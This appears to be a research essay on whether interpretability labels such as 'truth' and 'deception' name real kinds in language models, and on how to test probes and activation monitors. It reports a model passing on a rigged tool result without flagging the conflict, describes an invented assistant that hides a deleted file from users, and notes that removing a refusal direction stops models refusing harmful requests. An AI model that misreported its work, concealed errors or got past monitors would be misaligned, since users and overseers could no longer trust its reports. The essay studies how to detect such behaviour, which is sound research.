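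In the test for obedience, the prompt instructed the model to give the answer to $7 + 6$ in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. In the test for likelihood, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more probable. In the test for a character's beliefs, the prompt described a character who privately believed something false but might not say so.

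These tests are rival-vocabulary controls, and all eight earlier probes failed at least one. The team then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, adding cases where the answer conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. Because the new probe was trained to address one of the earlier probes' weaknesses, the result shows that the label could be made to hold up against known rival labels, but an unknown one may remain.

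Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that truth probes transferred well among facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Training on all the domains together still gave one direction that worked on all of them. They conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist, and that poor transfer between two domains doesn't show that the domains have nothing in common.

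### Four conditions for a belief

A direction that tracks truth is not automatically a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence on truth directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is usually right where the model should know the answer | Strong for simple facts |
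| Coherence | It respects negation, "and" and rewording | Good in middle layers, poor in early ones |
| Uniformity | The same method reads it across subjects | Good across many subjects, poor for flattery |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce output | Mixed |

Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds. But a representation that tracked "true and easy to check online" or "believed by most Westerners" would also be accurate on most test statements, and it could be coherent too. Uniformity is required partly for a practical reason. A model could track truth differently for every subject, but then researchers could not read its belief about a question whose answer they don't know.

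The use condition is the hardest to test because a belief affects behaviour only in combination with goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but say opposite things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and checking whether the model starts to recommend a newspaper for the rain.

Experiments have not yet clearly found a single direction that meets both of the last two conditions. When Marks and Tegmark altered their truth directions, they changed whether the model labeled a statement true. Ying and colleagues steered a model as it answered factual questions. Most of their specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one, by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the general direction also contained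 information about flattery. Still, a general truth direction could be a useful tool for researchers even if the model does not rely on it.

### Believing or accepting?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that present probes can't tell belief from what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer who thinks her client is guilty may still take his innocence for granted throughout the trial, which means she accepts it without believing it. What she accepts guides what she says, applies to many subjects and has to be fairly coherent, so acceptance could meet the four conditions as well. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with the purpose at hand. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study behaviour in many contexts before they look for mental states inside the model.

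Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, raises a broader form of the problem. Finding that a system represents an earthquake doesn't show whether it believes one has happened, wants one to happen or is only supposing that one has.

Context affects truth directions. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma report in *How Context Shapes Truth* that adding context usually increases the separation between true and false statements. Poulis and colleagues found that asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question. That alone doesn't favour acceptance over belief, because a model can store the same belief differently for a new task.

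The role-play experiments are closer to a test. von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, some of them playing characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a phrenologist. They placed both the true answer and the character's answer after the same character prompt. Many probes failed to pick out the true one, but the new probe separated true answers from false ones best overall. The model therefore still carries information about its usual answer while playing a character who disagrees.

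This is some evidence of a state that persists when the purpose changes, so the objection applies more to the usual training data than to probes in general. A fuller test would vary evidence and purpose separately. Researchers could give the model a new document about a disputed fact in one condition and a reason to argue for one side in the other. A belief should change in response to the document but not the reason to argue.

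von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by measuring what they call *default belief*, the answer that a model's ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. This is a narrower category than belief, but it is enough for a monitor that has to notice when the model says something else. Chalmers expects folk categories such as belief to need this sort of refinement for AI systems.

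### Why was "truth" easier to repair?

Researchers could check whether each statement was true without consulting the model, and they knew that adding "not" should reverse the answer. The probes failed in a regular way that suggested a missing variable. Reasoning has no equally simple rule, and the counterexamples involved a variety of unrelated phrases. They led to better labels, such as "openings that announce a plan", but these labels describe something other than reasoning.

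The methods also differed. After each failure, truth researchers could add the troublesome cases to the training data and train a new probe. Ma and colleagues used features from existing dictionaries, which they could only accept or reject. So we can't yet conclude that models use "truth" as a category but not "reasoning". A fair comparison would train a reasoning probe on Gemini's counterexamples and test it on new ones.

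A narrower label, such as "valid inference", would also help. The argument "All cats are animals, and Tom is a cat, so Tom is an animal" is valid, but "All cats are animals, and Tom is an animal, so Tom is a cat" uses the same words and is not. A probe that separated many such pairs, on subjects it had not seen, could not be relying on "so" or "therefore". The label is promising because Ying and colleagues' truth probes already transferred to statements of logic, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C".

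## What would make a label name a real kind?

Suppose researchers revised the label "deception" as they revised "truth", until it outperformed every alternative they could think of. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it named a real kind, because they disagree about what makes a kind real. Some of these disagreements affect what a developer should measure.

### Kinds as nodes in causal networks

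The nineteenth-century philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill thought that a good classification groups things so that we can make true generalisations about them. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, adds that causes make such generalisations hold. He describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties, or loose clusters of properties, with systematic causes and effects. Members of a kind don't need a hidden essence or the same microscopic structure.

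On this view, "deception" would name a kind in a language model if the model's deceptive behaviours had common causes and effects. For example, a reason to mislead and a listener who can't check might cause a model to state falsehoods, leave out awkward facts and keep its story consistent under questioning. If these behaviours occurred together in card games, sales talk and financial reports, researchers who found one could predict the others. The label could then name a kind even if no single feature produced all of them.

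Khalidi also expects mental kinds to cut across kinds of brain activity, and his reason goes beyond degeneracy and reuse. Scientists often classify a mental state partly by its history and surroundings. Someone who pictures a childhood party is remembering it only if the party happened and led to the picture. Someone else could have the same picture, with the same brain activity, and be imagining the party.

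If deception also depends on history, activations may not be enough to identify it. Two models could quote a customer the same false price, with the same activations, even though one learned to do so because its training rewarded overcharging and the other because somebody mistyped a price list. A person who counts training history as part of deception could call only the first model deceptive, but a monitor that reads activations alone could not tell the two apart.

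In *Muhammad Ali Khalidi's Cognitive Ontology*, Figdor (2023) doubts that history separates mental kinds from neural ones, since biologists also classify brains by their evolution. Khalidi accepts that neuroscientists sometimes use history, but thinks the history they use is usually not the history that matters for the mental kind.

Figdor also objects that Khalidi gives no rule for deciding which causal clusters are kinds, and that some of his clusters may not be causal at all. Khalidi defends innateness as a kind partly because traits that need little input to develop tend to be unlearned. Figdor replies that needing little input and being unlearned are positions on a single scale, so neither can cause the other. Researchers could easily make this mistake with deception by treating misleading statements as an effect of it, when they are part of its definition. They would learn something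 about causes if they found that models which deceive users also tend to delete log files.

### Does a kind need a single mechanism?

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a stricter theory, in which some mechanism keeps the properties of a kind together. In 2009, Carl Craver examined what this would mean in practice. Scientists would split a category when different mechanisms produce its members, and merge two categories that share a mechanism. Doctors, for instance, distinguish type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, from type 2, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Both raise blood sugar, but they need different treatment.

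Craver pointed out that people still have to decide how alike two mechanisms must be to count as the same, and where one mechanism stops and the next begins. The dispute over whether the clock and pizza networks use one algorithm or two is partly about these decisions.

If a model used separate mechanisms for phishing and forgery, a mechanist would split "deception" into two labels. Khalidi could keep the broad label, because he thinks many real kinds have no single underlying mechanism. The broad label could be better for predicting how the model will behave when questioned. But a developer who wanted to stop the behaviour by removing a direction would need the two narrower labels, because removing the phishing mechanism would leave the forgery mechanism in place.

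### Could a network have no beliefs at all?

Eliminativists think that folk psychology is a false theory and that scientists should replace terms such as "belief", as they replaced the four humours. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon connected this idea to neural networks in 1990. They argued that folk psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate items with separate effects. Suppose Alice wants to read her email and to talk to her assistant, and either desire would be a reason to go to the office. We assume that only one of these desires may have made her go today.

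Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. The network stored all 16 in the same set of connections. When they trained another network on the same statements plus one more, its connections had different strengths throughout. The researchers could not identify any part of either network as the belief that dogs have fur, or ask whether that belief had caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs.

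If the argument applies to language models, "deception" may not name a real kind, because deceiving someone requires an intention and usually a contrary belief. But the argument is about stored information. Chalmers distinguishes stored beliefs, which in a neural network would be in the weights, from judgements active at a given moment, which would be in the activations. A model could store all its facts inseparably in the same weights and still have a separate activation direction for "this statement is false" while it writes an answer.

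Even closely related facts may be stored partly separately. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues edited one layer of GPT-J, an open language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. The edit affected more than one sentence, but it did not carry over to related sentences as widely as a change in belief would.

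Chalmers replies to eliminativists that, even if categories such as belief need refining, it is hard to explain people or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world. This is a good reason to keep some such categories, but researchers could still drop "deception".

### Real patterns and useful fictions

Daniel Dennett took a position between realism and eliminativism in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He argued that a pattern is real if it can be used to describe the data more briefly than a list of every detail would. The description can be imperfect, as long as the description and a list of its exceptions are together shorter than the full list.

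Suppose a feature is active on 500 of 1,000 passages. Recording which ones takes about 1,000 bits, or one yes-or-no answer per passage. If a label predicts the activity correctly for a share $1-p$ of the passages, someone who knows the label needs only a list of its errors, which takes about

$$1000 \times \left[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right] \text{ bits}$$

plus a few more for the label itself. A label that is right 90% of the time reduces the list to about 470 bits, and one that is right 99% of the time reduces it to about 80. If "deception" is the first label and "broken promises" is the second, both describe real patterns, but "broken promises" describes the feature better.

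This standard is easy to meet. A label that is right only 70% of the time still saves more than 100 bits, so "choleric" might pass as well. Dennett accepted that different people can find different real patterns in the same data and tolerate different amounts of error. His test is therefore better at ranking labels than at separating real kinds from unreal ones.

An instrumentalist treats a label as a tool. On this view, we should keep "deception" for as long as it helps us predict or control a model, even if the ranking reveals nothing about reality. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a related position called fictionalism, on which we can talk as if models have beliefs, without thinking that they do, because it makes conversation easier.

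Dennett applied his idea mainly to behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain the resulting view of the mind, interpretationism. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. A model would then be deceptive if deception best explained its behaviour, whether or not it had a "deception" feature.

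Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to this approach, since small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. The second reply is risky, because almost any inconsistency could then count as a lie. To test it, researchers would have to predict from the supposed goal which answers will change and in which direction.

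### Reading attitudes from the inside

Chalmers wants researchers to look inside models for *propositional attitudes*, states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Identifying the active concepts is not enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

He proposes a system for *thought logging*, which would list a model's most important attitudes as they change. For a model that sells used cars, the log might record the goal of selling a customer the car, 95% confidence that the car was in a crash, and the action of telling her it was never damaged. This would be strong evidence of deception, even though the word isn't in the log. On this approach, "deception" names a combination of attitudes, and there may be no single feature for it.

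Chalmers similarly argues that the sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may correspond to a tendency in the model's behaviour, since a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery or even having the concept. A "deception" feature could correspond to the concept of deception, a judgement that someone is lying, a goal of misleading the user, or a tendency to mislead people. Only the last two would directly concern the model's honesty.

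Present methods can recover only parts of such a log. Feng and colleagues, whose work Chalmers describes, recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" by combining probes for names and countries with a test for which name goes with which country. Sparse autoencoders don't show how the concepts they find combine. Neither method reliably distinguishes goals from beliefs.

Researchers also need a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Goldstein and Levinstein examine five conditions from such theories: that the state carries information, affects behaviour, takes part in recognisable reasoning, mirrors the structure of what it represents, and arose through selection. They find strong evidence that language models meet all five to some degree. But they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable tendencies to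 act.

### Should behaviour come first?

Friedman and Duede, who object that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, think researchers should begin by studying behaviour in many settings. They borrow an example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone would work out that birds can fly by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Someone who has watched birds flap their wings knows what to look for in a feather.

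Internal evidence can also be hard to interpret without such knowledge. Friedman and Duede discuss a model that chose a rhyme in advance for the end of a line of verse, while another possible rhyme still influenced how it wrote the line. People who intend to do something often keep a backup plan in mind and act in ways that leave it open, so the other rhyme's influence doesn't necessarily mean that the model was not committed to its choice and so had no real intention.

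They suggest varying a model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. The length of the conversation matters. Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, for example on banning single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which cutlery to use. After the models had debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices often changed. A "deception" label that researchers have tested only at the start of conversations could therefore fail later.

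Friedman and Duede also want *severe* tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. To test whether a model is deceiving a buyer, researchers could remove the incentive, for instance by telling it the car has already been sold. A model with a fixed habit of praising cars would probably keep praising the car, while one that was trying to make a sale should become more candid.

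Behaviour may still not be enough when one model lies in the same words another would use honestly, as in Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison of true and false denials. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods. It would be sensible to use behaviour to find out which situations matter, and internal methods to distinguish cases that look the same.

### What a model learns from human descriptions of minds

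The main difference between language models and brains is that language models learned from human writing, and none of these theories was designed for such a system. Training adjusts a language model to predict text in which writers attribute people's behaviour to beliefs and desires, whereas evolution did not select neurons to predict such text.

Suppose a thief in a story falsely tells a guard that he has lost his key. A model can better predict what the thief will say next if it represents that the thief has the key, that the guard believes him and that he wants to get past. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same argument about physics, where representing how objects behave would help a model predict the words in a textbook. As with "choleric", representing folk-psychological categories can therefore help a model predict text even if those categories don't describe the human brain.

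This argument supports "deception" as a *content*, something that the model represents about the people in a text. It gives much weaker support for deception as a *state* that drives the model's own behaviour, because a model could represent deception in others without deceiving anyone itself.

Human writing is also a product of human minds, and people may lack words for some of the causes of their behaviour. If tired writers make characteristic mistakes, training rewards a model for representing tiredness, whether or not anyone mentions it. If folk psychology is badly wrong about why people act, a model that predicts them well may need both the categories people use to describe behaviour and others that match its real causes. The training argument gives no reason to expect those other categories to have familiar names.

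After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the model only predicts text, a mistake Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They discuss an argument by Mollo and Millière that rewards for accurate answers can give internal states the function of representing the world outside the text. Rewards based on people's preferences could also favour a state that tracks what a particular kind of rater will fail to notice. That state would matter a great deal for deception, but there is little reason to expect ordinary language to have a word for it.

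### When the model plays a human-like character

Developers also train chatbots to answer as a consistent assistant, which they describe in human terms such as "helpful" and "honest". If a model writes the thief's lines by representing what the thief wants, it may write the assistant's lines by representing what the assistant wants. Representing the assistant as someone with a secret would then make secretive answers more likely, so a category the model learned for representing characters in stories would also help cause its own behaviour.

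The representation of an intention to mislead would do much of what such an intention does in a person, whether we attribute the deception to the model or to its character. A novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying, and someone could say the same of the model, but the assistant's words go to a real customer who may act on them.

The connection fails if the model's behaviour is only a trained reflex, as it may be in the model that gives Alice wrong answers. Researchers can test for this by finding a direction that is active when fictional characters deceive one another, then removing it while the assistant misleads a user. If the assistant becomes honest and otherwise behaves normally, the model was probably using the same category for both kinds of deception.

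The evidence so far varies by label. Claude uses the same emotion vectors for fictional people and for its own replies, and some of these vectors affect its behaviour. But most of the deception features in *The Secret Agenda* stayed inactive while models lied. A model may therefore use some human categories to produce its own behaviour and others mainly to describe people.

### A "deception" feature and a magic trick

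Suppose a "deception" feature is active on a passage in which a magician makes a coin disappear. Either the feature means "deception" and the model has made an error, or the feature means something wider, such as "deception or magic trick", and the model has made no error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In a classic example, someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. If a state means whatever activates it, the person's "horse" state means "horse or cow at night" and can never be wrong. The LessWrong dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies this example to neural networks.

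The most popular solution appeals to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why evolution preserved hearts. Pumping is therefore its function, and a heart that stops is malfunctioning. In a network, training takes the place of evolution. If the feature's activity on magic tricks helped the model predict text about them, that could explain why training preserved the activity, and the wider meaning is more plausible. If the activity made those predictions worse, it looks like an error. Researchers can estimate whether it helped by switching the feature off on passages about magic and measuring how the model's predictions change.

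Function may not determine a single meaning, though. Toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favoured it because it helped them catch flies. The toad's history fits both the claim that the state represents flies and the claim that it represents small, dark, moving things. Training could likewise have preserved the feature because it helps to predict that someone will be surprised, which happens in both fraud and magic. Selection also acts on the whole network, so a later part may correct a detector that is often wrong.

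Jerry Fodor proposed a different solution, which Goldstein and Levinstein explain with zebras. A mule painted with stripes can make someone think "zebra", but only because real zebras do. Zebras would still have this effect if nobody painted mules, but painted mules would lose it if zebras did. To apply this to the feature, researchers could train some small models on text without magic tricks and others on text without any other deception, then see which activity remains. This would be expensive for a large model, and they would need a way to recognise the same feature in each model.

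A reader of the dialogue suggests looking at the expectations that follow from the state. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark expects to see a horse when the light comes on. If raising the "deception" feature during the magic show makes the model predict a furious audience and a call to the police, the model is misclassifying the trick as fraud. If it predicts gasps and applause, the feature probably has a wider meaning, such as "someone is creating a false impression". A magician does create one, so the label "deception" might be correct in a broad sense that includes harmless tricks.

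Millière and Buckner describe how researchers can confirm an error once they have a theory of what a state means. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular noun, researchers can check whether its activations represent the noun as plural, change only that representation, and see whether the verb becomes singular. They could run the same test when a model wrongly warns a user that a stage magician is a criminal. If reducing a feature removes this warning but leaves other warnings about fraud in place, the feature probably misrepresented the magician.

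Another commenter on the dialogue suggests that the sparse autoencoder may be at fault. The model might distinguish magic from fraud using a direction that the dictionary failed to recover. The repair would be more training if the model made an error, a new label if the feature has a wider meaning, and a better dictionary if the autoencoder is at fault.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

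Experiments can show whether a model's deceptive behaviours have common causes and effects, how many mechanisms produce them, and whether removing one mechanism leaves the others working. They can also show whether the model uses the same representations for a lying character and for its own misleading answers. Eliminativists, mechanists and interpretationists could agree on all these results.

Suppose that deceptive behaviours in some model reliably go together, that three separate mechanisms produce them, and that no single feature is active in every case. The theories would still describe the model differently:

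| View | What to say about "deception" in this model |
|---|---|
| Khalidi's causal networks | It is a real kind that cuts across three mechanisms |
| Mechanistic account | It should be split into three kinds |
| Dennett's real patterns | It is a real pattern in the model's behaviour |
| Instrumentalism | It is worth keeping while it is useful |
| Eliminativism | Names for the three mechanisms should replace it |

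People who hold these views can expect the same results from the next experiment, so their remaining disagreement is about what "real" should mean. Chalmers similarly says that several notions are close to the ordinary notion of belief, and that disputes over which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal.

The role of history is harder to classify. Experiments can show how training produced a false answer, but they can't settle whether an answer with the same activations but a different origin deserves the same name. By contrast, labeling one of the three mechanisms "deception" and assuming that the label covers the other two is a plain factual error.

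## How should features be named and labels tested?

If three different mechanisms produce deception, a researcher who labels only one of them "deception" can discover the mistake by testing the label on cases that the other two produce. Researchers have not agreed on which tests a label should pass, and some would prefer to give features new words or no words.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

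Gupta and colleagues, who showed that sarcasm and rehearsed lines can set off deception probes, also propose three levels of evidence for claims about human-like failures in AI:

| Level | Claim | Support it needs | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model produces a defined behaviour at some rate | Measurements in a stated setting | Monitoring and further study |
| Functional | The behaviour has a safety-relevant effect in realistic use | Consistent effects across prompts and settings, usually checked with people | A stronger case for restricting deployment |
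| Causal-mechanistic | A particular cause produces the behaviour | Interventions and tests of rival explanations | Safety arguments that must hold in new conditions |

A study doesn't have to work through the levels in order. Researchers can find the cause of a narrow behaviour without showing that it harms anyone. Gupta and colleagues recommend the example of Arditi and colleagues, who identified a direction for refusal in several open models. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, but their scores on general tests stayed about the same. The general tests matter because a badly damaged model might also stop refusing.

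Readers usually take a word like "deception" as a causal claim, even when the evidence is only behavioural. Gupta and colleagues would keep the word but have each study define it in measurable terms and state what the definition excludes. They suggest, for instance, defining deception as output that systematically makes an evaluator less accurate about some known fact. That is easy to measure, but it would include output that sincerely repeats a popular misconception, so "misleading output" would be a better name.

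The measurements also depend on the scoring method. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same responses with different judge models and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. If a judge model is used to classify responses as deceptive, the hit rate of a "deception" feature could vary just as much.

A feature can be a good detector of a behaviour even if removing it changes nothing, because the direction that best predicts a behaviour often differs from the one that best steers it. A failed intervention is therefore evidence only against the claim that the feature causes the behaviour.

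### What does the feature contribute?

Changing a model's behaviour by intervening on a feature does not show what the feature does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (the operation that the component performs). A zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when researchers briefly silence one region of its brain, but recovers after they destroy the region permanently. The bird can therefore sing without the region, and the sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits. Switching off a "deception" feature might likewise stop a lie by disrupting other parts of the model.

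To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues want researchers to name the operation it performs, predict where an intervention should have effects and what should stay the same, and find out how components depend on one another. For example, while a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area signal which movement is coming. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the pattern of activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. Either half can keep the plan and restore it in the other. If two features in a model might support each other in this way, researchers should also switch off both at once.

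Hu and colleagues advise treating even the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding the individual neurons selective for it. Someone who finds a good "deception" feature could run the same check by removing it and training a probe to detect deception from what remains. If the probe works just as well, the feature is only one part of how the model represents deception, and the label may belong to a larger group of features.

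### New words for machine concepts

These tests begin with a familiar word as the label and can then correct it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should instead coin new words, because people and models divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, in 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment$_M$, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has yet worked out.

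They also make new words that users can put into ordinary prompts. For each word, they add an embedding (an initial list of numbers) and train it on preferences between responses, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One such word controlled the length of the model's responses, and another made repeated responses more varied. A third, good$_M$, stood for the model's own standard of quality, and prompts that used it helped show which responses the model rates highly.

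If a word is trained to stand for response length, anyone can check it by counting the length of the responses. A word trained on preferences for deceptive responses would be harder to check, and like a concept vector, it could pick up anything else those responses had in common. Because the model's weights stay fixed, the word can only draw on abilities the model already has, but it could draw on several at once.

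A sceptic could also object that someone still has to explain the new word in old ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept at length, but they think such a description would be too clumsy to use. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a good reason to have a short name, but it doesn't explain what sentiment$_M$ means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it, and say a successful new word has to name something just beyond what people already know.

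People can learn such a concept from examples, as the grandmasters seem to have done with AlphaZero's, but only if the concept is one that humans can grasp. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the attempt to explain networks mechanistically can succeed only if a similar assumption holds, that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to handle new cases. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

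If a monitor uses a new label such as "deception$_M$", the label would need to come with a list of what it predicts, because a reviewer who sees only that a response scored high on it will probably read it as "deception".

### Features as numbered inputs

A detector can use features without any names. Researchers give a classifier the strength of every feature on examples that they have marked as deceptive or honest, and it learns how much weight to give each one:

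$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + \sum_i \beta_i f_i(x))}}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\beta_i$ is its learned weight and $a$ is an offset. Feature 4,017 gets a large weight if it helps to separate the examples, so a wrong label can't affect the result.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that detectors using sparse autoencoders outperformed probes on raw activations, and recommended them when computing power is limited. Otherwise, it recommended prompted probing, which combines a probe with a prompt about the monitoring task, because it needs less training data and works well on new cases. Smith and colleagues had earlier found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which suggests that the best method depends on the task.

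Numbered features can also identify a concept in combination. Zhang and colleagues describe a way to check whether a dictionary has any features that can do this, alone or together. Researchers take every feature that is active on all examples of the concept, then collect all the inputs on which all of those features are active. If those inputs are all examples of the concept, the combination matches it exactly. The feature that is active on both tigers and cars doesn't match the concept of tigers alone, but it could when combined with a feature for animals.

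These methods still rely on a human category, because someone has to mark the training examples. Labels can help expose badly chosen examples. If a detector trained on the insider-trading responses in *The Secret Agenda* gave its largest weights to features labelled for trading, a developer would suspect that the examples were badly chosen.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons in open models without using marked examples. They looked instead at the passages that activated each neuron, automatic descriptions of it, and its contribution to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on marked examples. Descriptions are therefore most useful when marked examples are scarce, as they are for strategic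 deception.

### Turning activations into sentences

A short label leaves out most of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to write several short paragraphs instead. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Training reduces the average error

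$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt one. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that nobody can directly check what an activation encodes, so the team counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance.

Human categories enter the process before this training begins. A verbalizer without preparation writes nonsense, so the team first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to read a text and imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The team says this inevitably introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persisted through the later training.

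Accurate reconstruction doesn't remove such biases. Suppose that a direction $u$ tracks how few options remain. If the verbalizer writes "desperate" whenever $u$ is strong, and the reconstructor turns "desperate" back into $u$, the reconstruction error is zero. It would also be zero if both models used "trapped" instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, which is good evidence against a secret code in the exact wording. But a wrong label is still wrong after translation, so this test doesn't show that "desperate" is the correct label.

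Independent checks are more informative. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

The team also tested descriptions by editing them. They told Opus that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions and steered Opus with the difference between them. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. The description had therefore captured something that affected the choice, although the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

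The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text didn't mention. General themes and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were right more often. But the team could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, not those about what was happening inside the model.

Even an accurate description needs interpretation. In one test, the team rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions referred to deception when Opus gave the number, but not before. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. Someone who searched the descriptions for "deception" could easily have concluded that it had planned to deceive.

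Related tools, called activation oracles, answer researchers' questions about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being tested. The category therefore comes from the researcher's question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift an oracle's scores by about 10%, and that an oracle can base a false answer on the content of the question.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks and towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at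 solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what it writes may miss more.

Compute is another limit. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe every activation in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. A developer could use a feature or probe, which takes less compute, to choose which activations to describe, but would then miss anything the feature or probe didn't detect.

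### Testing a "concealment" feature

Suppose a developer finds a feature labeled "concealment" and wants to use it to monitor a coding assistant. She defines concealment as misleading the user by leaving out a fact that the assistant knows and the user needs. Honest ignorance and open refusals don't count. The results that follow are invented.

To compare matched cases, the developer collects 400 tasks in which the assistant accidentally deletes a file and sees a message about it. Half of its reports mention the loss and half don't. The feature fires on 70% of the silent reports and 5% of the others, a Bayes factor of 14. In another 200 tasks, the message never reaches the assistant. Its reports also omit the loss, but the feature fires on only 6% of them, so the omission alone doesn't activate it. She also shows the silent reports to users, and most of them believe that their files are safe.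 This is functional evidence about the behaviour, whatever the feature means.

Next she tests whether the feature responds to surface cues. She tries texts about secrecy in which the assistant hides nothing, such as a summary of a political cover-up and a translation of a liar's email, and the feature fires on 4% of them. When she rewrites the silent reports in different words and runs them through the model again, the feature still fires on 66% of them.

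**A rival label.** "Withholding information" fits all these results too. The two labels make different predictions when the assistant openly refuses to share something, because it withholds information without misleading anyone:

| Case | "Concealment" predicts | "Withholding information" predicts | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about a deleted file | Active | Active | 70% |
| Openly refuses to share a password | Inactive | Active | 64% |
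| Admits deleting a file | Inactive | Inactive | 5% |

The rival label fits better, so the developer changes the name.

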